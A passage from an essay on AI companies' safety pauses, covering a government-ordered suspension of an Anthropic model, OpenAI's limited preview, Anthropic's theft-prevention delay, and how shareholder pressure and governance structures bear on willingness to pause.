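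Governments also forced some delays. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model on national security grounds. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI then limited the preview of its next model, GPT-5.6, to trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. Neither delay shows how careful the companies are. As with the DC-10 in 1979, the government could stop a leading product whatever its maker wanted. That power may also give developers a reason to act before they receive an order.

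Anthropic's month-long delay looks more voluntary, but the theft it was meant to prevent would have hurt largely Anthropic, whose models are very expensive to build. A thief could also have used a stolen model to attack others, so the delay may well have protected the public too. It still resembles the care that nuclear operators take with faults that shut down their reactors, and it does not show that Anthropic would wait as long to prevent harm that would cost it nothing.

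The list of pauses is also incomplete in a way that favours rich and prominent firms. Anthropic disclosed its delay in a prospectus, where it had to warn investors about anything that could hurt its business. A small private developer that stopped training for a month might not tell anyone. We also don't know how many times each of these companies found a problem and carried on.

### Pressure from shareholders

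Anthropic began selling shares to the public in late 2026, which may change its incentives. Yeni Şafak reports that its revenue grew 145 percent in the second quarter and 45 percent in the third, and that its valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion as it prepared the sale. Investors who care that much about one quarter's growth will not welcome a long pause. The studies of workplaces that just met their earnings forecasts suggest that pressure to satisfy investors can harm safety even at a profitable company.

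Anthropic's founders have tried to protect themselves from shareholder pressure for growth. In its *Form S-1* (2026), Anthropic explains that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its owners' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake chooses the majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, so outside shareholders cannot simply replace the managers if growth slows.

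These arrangements allow the managers to put safety ahead of profit but do not force them to. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he regards as a good governance body but not one devoted to AI safety. The managers who gained protection from takeovers in the 1980s used it mainly to avoid difficult decisions. Founders may care more about their company's purpose than those managers did, but founder control does not guarantee this. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders hold a majority at its parent company, yet both companies scored lower than Anthropic on safety and weakened their promises to pause.
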